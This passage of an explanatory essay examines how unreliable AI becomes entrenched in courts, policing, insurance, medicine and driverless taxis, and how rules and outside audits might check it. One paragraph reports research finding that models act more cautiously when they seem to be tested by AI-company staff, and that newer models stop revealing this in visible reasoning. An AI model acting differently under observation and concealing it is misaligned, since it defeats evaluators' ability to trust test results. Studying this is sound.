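Lawyers have repeatedly filed briefs that cite cases a chatbot made up. By the end of 2025, a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 700 court decisions dealing with invented material. The database includes only instances that courts noticed, so the total doesn't measure how often chatbots make things up.

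Anyone can catch this kind of error by looking up the case, but people often don't. In September 2025, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 over a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from earlier cases were fabricated. The court refused to award legal costs to the other side, whose lawyers hadn't spotted the fabrications. The following month, two federal judges acknowledged that their staff had used AI to draft orders containing serious errors. The judges had already withdrawn the orders.

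Legal citations invented by AI are unlikely to become entrenched. A lawyer who files one risks a fine and public embarrassment, the opposing lawyer has a reason to look for it, and software can check every citation in a brief against a database.

Errors in police reports are harder to catch. In 2024 the body-camera company Axon released Draft One, which turns audio from an officer's camera into a draft report for the officer to edit and sign. The digital rights group EFF found in 2025 that the program did not keep the original draft, so nobody could later tell which words the officer had written. An Axon manager had said that keeping drafts would create "disclosure headaches" for its customers. Since January 2026 California has required police to label AI-drafted reports and keep the first draft.

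In Heber City, Utah, AI software that drafts police reports wrote that an officer had turned into a frog, apparently because a Disney film was playing in the background. Any officer would correct that, but might miss a plausible error about who spoke first or whether a suspect agreed to a search. An officer who reads the draft before writing anything may also come to remember the incident as the draft describes it, and the officer's testimony would then be weak evidence that the report is accurate.

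The benefits are uncertain too. In a randomised trial at the police department in Manchester, New Hampshire, Ian Adams and colleagues found in 2024 that officers using the software did not finish their reports any faster.

### Automation bias and shared errors

Most of these systems rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. Automation bias weakens this protection by leading people to follow the software's bad advice despite evidence against it, and to overlook problems it doesn't flag.

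Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured the first effect in 2023. They showed 27 radiologists mammograms, each with a classification that supposedly came from an AI system, and deliberately made some of the classifications wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time when the classification was correct and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

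Suppose a program is wrong in 5 percent of cases. If reviewers catch four in five of these mistakes, 1 percent of the final decisions will be wrong. If they catch only one in five, as the least experienced radiologists did, 4 percent will be wrong. Real systems make fewer mistakes than the one in this experiment appeared to, but that may make reviewers worse at catching them, because a reviewer who almost never finds a mistake has little reason to keep looking.

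When many institutions use the same program, they repeat the same mistakes. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan imagine two firms hiring in turn from one group of applicants. If both use the same ranking, the second firm takes the next name on a list whose errors have already affected the first firm's choice. If the second firm has its own staff rank the applicants, it gets a fresh assessment of everyone who is left. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the two firms can hire worse people on average by sharing an algorithm, even if it is more accurate than either firm's staff. Each firm may still do better by using the algorithm whatever the other does, in which case neither has a reason to stop.

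Shared mistakes harm the applicants more obviously. If five employers each wrongly reject 10 percent of good applicants, and their mistakes are independent, all five will reject about one good applicant in 100,000. If they use the same program, all five will reject the same one in ten. Using programs from different companies may not solve the problem. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025 and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time.

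### Why AI systems may be easier to correct

One advantage of shared software is that a single repair can reach every user. A company can replace a model on its own servers within hours, whereas retraining every hair examiner in the United States would take much longer. The advantage is smaller when each customer has to install the new version. Three years after Epic replaced its sepsis model, many hospitals still had not installed the replacement.

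AI systems are also quick to test. A researcher can run 10,000 old cases through a program in an afternoon and repeat the test with one detail changed, such as the patient's sex. Studying human examiners on that scale would take years. But the researcher still needs to know the right answer in each case, and more computing power can't establish whether someone lied or whether a student wrote their own take-home essay.

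A program can also record every input and output, and such records would have helped defendants in the hair and bite-mark cases. But a company may choose not to keep the records that matter, as Draft One shows, and Horizon's error log didn't help operators while the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled it.

In some uses, AI is already better than what it replaced. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists usually read each mammogram, or to screening in which AI decided which mammograms needed a second reader and highlighted suspicious areas. In results published in 2025, screening with AI detected 29 percent more cancers, with no significant increase in false positives and 44 percent less reading work for radiologists. Automation bias evidently did not cancel out the benefit. A hospital that refused this system because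 of the polygraph's history would be making a mistake.

When AI systems improve rapidly, test results go out of date. Coston and colleagues point out that a system that works well today can stop working well after a change in policy or in the people it judges. An update can have the same effect. To be 95 percent confident that a program makes a serious mistake in fewer than one case in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 cases in a row without one. If the maker changes the program every month, the tester has to repeat the test each time, and old test cases lose their value if the new version was trained on them. A court may also hear how accurate the current version is when the police used an earlier one.

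Modern AI models pose a further difficulty because they may behave differently during tests. In August 2026, the research group Transluce reported an experiment that gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the person seemed to work at an AI company. Older models sometimes wrote in their visible reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the behaviour harder to spot.

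### Waymo's crash record

Driverless taxis are a high-stakes use of AI in which mistakes are hard to hide. A crash leaves damaged cars and often a police report or an insurance claim, and researchers can compare how often the taxis crash with how often human drivers do on similar roads.

Waymo, the largest American operator, calculated that its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes in 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have been, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). The difference was 841 crashes, which implies about 185 for Waymo and about 1,025 for human drivers over the same distance.

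This is the company's own analysis, but outsiders have reached a similar conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, found that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Its study covered about 50 million miles. The gap was 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), so a city considering driverless taxis may not see the average reduction.

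The data are also still too limited to show much about deaths. American drivers are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles, so 271 million miles of ordinary driving would involve only about three deaths.

California's regulator acted on a specific danger from Waymo's driverless cars despite their good average safety record. On November 11, 2026, it barred the cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). Its cars kept running on city streets.

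Waymo had offered freeway rides to the public for only about a year, so most of its record came from other roads. Several cars made the same mistake, as one would expect from shared software. But California could restrict one use of the technology without proving that the cars were worse than human drivers overall or waiting for someone to die. It had this power because Waymo needs the state's permission to operate, whereas nobody had similar power over bite-mark analysis.

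Waymo also pays for many of its own mistakes through repairs, legal claims and lost business, but an insurer whose software wrongly denies care may pay nothing unless the patient appeals.

### Rule 707 and the EU AI Act

The proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would be the closest thing to such a gatekeeper for AI used as evidence in American courts. The draft covers machine output that no expert presents, except output from simple scientific instruments.

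The proposal was open to public comment from August 2025 to February 2026. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafted it, held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, thought the rule too broad, Proskauer reports. The Justice Department argued that Rule 702 already covers AI evidence and that the proposal addressed a speculative future problem. According to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), the American Bar Association also called the proposal redundant, and the committee planned a small conference on the draft for autumn 2026.

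The critics are right that Rule 702 could do much of what Rule 707 would have done if judges applied it strictly to prosecutors' evidence, but judges seldom have. Even so, Rule 707 would not have covered most of the uses described here. Insurance decisions and student discipline rarely reach a federal trial. Once an officer signs a police report, it becomes the officer's account, even if software wrote the first draft. Police usually use facial recognition as an investigative lead, and it is not presented in court.

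The EU's AI Act reaches further because it applies before anything goes wrong. Its list of high-risk uses includes software that grades students, detects cheating in tests or helps police assess evidence. Makers must manage risks, document accuracy, build in automatic logs and design for human oversight that takes account of automation bias. But for most uses on the list, the maker checks its own compliance. The list also covers pricing and risk assessment in health insurance, but does not mention private insurers' decisions on claims.

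The Act originally set August 2, 2026, as the start of most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards were not ready. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the start to December 2, 2027, for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A delay gives makers time to do the work properly, but institutions will also have longer to become dependent on systems whose accuracy nobody has had to demonstrate.

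### Outside auditors for six AI companies

The United States has relied more on voluntary promises. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on the safety of frontier models, the most capable AI systems. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), it calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a committee of independent board members to oversee the rest. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

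In December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by December 31 and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by January 31, 2027. They will also "aim" for the board committees to meet by then, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they set no date for the auditors to finish.

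Under the accord, each company will choose and pay its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not say who is qualified, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells such audits and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the accord does leave these questions open. A company could therefore hire the firm that helped design its controls to judge whether they work. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, similarly objects that the companies can define the scope of their own oversight.

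Whether an audit is sound probably depends more on who controls its scope and findings than on who pays for it. The organisations that used polygraph screening and bullet matching commissioned sound reviews of them, which outside scientists conducted and published. The Post Office also commissioned a review of Horizon, from Second Sight, but it played down the findings and ended Second Sight's work.

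Under the accord, the auditors report to the board committee, and Mascellino mentions no duty to publish their reports. Two weeks before the signing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a more open arrangement, in which outside evaluators would work inside AI companies and could publish their findings. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not a finding that was merely unfavourable. Two specialists who spoke to Krywko were doubtful. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thought any right to redact defeated the purpose. He also worried that auditors working inside a company would make friends there, and the legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture".

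Some secrecy is hard to avoid, since a detailed account of how to misuse a model could help people misuse it. A regulator could read the full report without publishing it, but the accord does not create a regulator.

These audits will mostly examine whether powerful models could help with cyberattacks or weapons, or enter systems without authorization. They are not designed to check whether an insurer's software denies the right claims, even if that software runs on one of the same models.

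### Which uses are most likely to become entrenched

The table ranks the main uses of AI by a judgment of how closely they resemble the older technologies that lasted, starting with the closest.

| Use of AI | Who bears most of the errors | How errors come to light | Who could force a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denying insurance claims | Patients | Only if someone appeals | State regulators, courts, Medicare |
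| Drafting police reports | Suspects and defendants | By comparison with the video | Legislatures, prosecutors |
| Detecting AI-written essays | Students | Only if a student can show drafts | Each school or university |
| Legal research | Clients, and lawyers who get caught | Anyone can look up the case | Judges |
| Reading mammograms | Patients | Follow-up tests and later cancers | Hospitals and device regulators |
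| Driving taxis | Passengers, other road users and the company | Crashes and complaints | State and federal regulators |

Unreliable AI is most likely to become entrenched in health insurance, because its mistakes save the insurer money and most patients never contest them. AI lie detection in security vetting would be about as likely to become entrenched if agencies adopted it, since they seldom learn who lied and publish little about their tests. Police facial recognition ranks near the middle because the software can be very accurate, but defendants often don't know it was used. AI mammogram reading and driverless taxis are the least likely, because outsiders can measure how well they work and someone has the power to restrict them.

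Companies replace AI models so quickly that no single model is likely to stay in use as long as the polygraph has, but the practice built around a model can last much longer. For example, an insurer could install a better program every year for a decade and still not know how many of its uncontested claim denials were wrong.
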